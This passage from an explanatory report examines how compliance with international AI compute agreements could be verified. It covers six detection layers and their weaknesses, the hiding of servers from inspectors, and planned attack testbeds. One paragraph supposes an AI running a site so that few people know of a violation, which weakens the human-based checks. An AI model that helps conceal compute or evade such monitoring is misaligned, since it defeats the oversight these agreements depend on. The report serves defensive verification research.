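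The verifier should accept an innocent explanation only for the mismatch it explains. If the operator shows that one server has a broken power supply, another server that stopped responding the same morning still needs its own explanation. The verifier should also keep a record of past explanations, because a third failed power supply in the same week would be a reason to investigate further.

When the prover is a cloud company, a customer may have committed the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report the violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Failure to report would then be evidence of complicity. They also keep verification separate from punishment, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

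### Six layers

Baker and colleagues developed the fullest published combination of methods from existing research and 18 expert interviews. The verifier's four tasks are to confirm that declared computing happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no large hidden clusters exist. The scheme has six *layers*, each a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks, so in principle any one layer could verify an agreement by itself.

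| Layer | What it uses | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Basic versions exist; robust ones may require new chips |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | Need development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-runs of declared work | Need development; imprecise |
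| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Closest to ready; depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Have precedents; depend on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and computer intrusion | In use already; hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. The technical ones need more time because they must withstand attack. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. A hardware flaw may be impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Monitoring devices outside the chip can be added to existing machines, but precise monitoring could require one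 for every chip, or millions in total.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Their estimate implied a tested design by late 2026, but the leading public projects were still building pilots then.

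Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time. Independence is less plausible if an AI runs the site, because the three layers based on people all work better when many people know about a violation. The technical papers for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini listed 287 and 1,254 contributors, but moving eight servers might involve only two people. If nobody useful to the verifier knows about the violation and those three layers fail, the chance that the other three also miss it is 12.5 per cent.

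The scheme is also designed to detect violations far larger than the 64 accelerators hidden in the example. A discrepancy that small could easily fall within the margin of error, particularly in the sensor layer. Someone checking a claim of exactly 1,024 chips would need to add precise counting to the six layers.

### How much has anyone attacked?

Amodo Design's *Verification SitRep* grades the field and places adversarial testing, in which skilled attackers try to defeat a system, among the least developed areas. According to Lucid Computing's summary of the grades, the basic algorithms have advanced significantly, but almost nothing else needed to turn them into a working system has.

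Two pilots could change this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes one, the firm's project to combine network taps with statistical checks of re-run work on a rack of H200s. The other is Lucid Computing's testbed, where attackers will try to fake attestations, substitute firmware, flood the network and open the machines. Lucid's targets include detecting when someone moves a GPU without permission and fixing every serious flaw the attackers find. The company says the testbed won't be a "treaty-grade verification stack" and can't cover undeclared machines.

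In August 2026, tomsmilton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers worldwide worked full time on AI verification technology, and that total spending on research for international agreements had been less than £15 million. He runs Amodo and is open about his interest in government funding, so these estimates come from an insider and are not independent. If they are roughly right, the absence of a known attack is not reassuring, because so few people have worked on these systems.

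Making enough equipment is another obstacle. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says that someone must check whether factories could produce secure taps quickly enough. He also lists unanswered questions about tapping the fast links between accelerators, including whether a light signal needs amplifying after a splitter divides it.

tomsmilton argues that development should happen in public, but that serious attacks on the finished systems require the skills of a national cyber agency. He suggests using British data centres for trials, and points to mock weapons inspections that the United Kingdom ran at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A similar exercise for AI hardware could hide eight servers from one team of inspectors and leave another team an honest hall with a broken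 power supply, then compare their verdicts.
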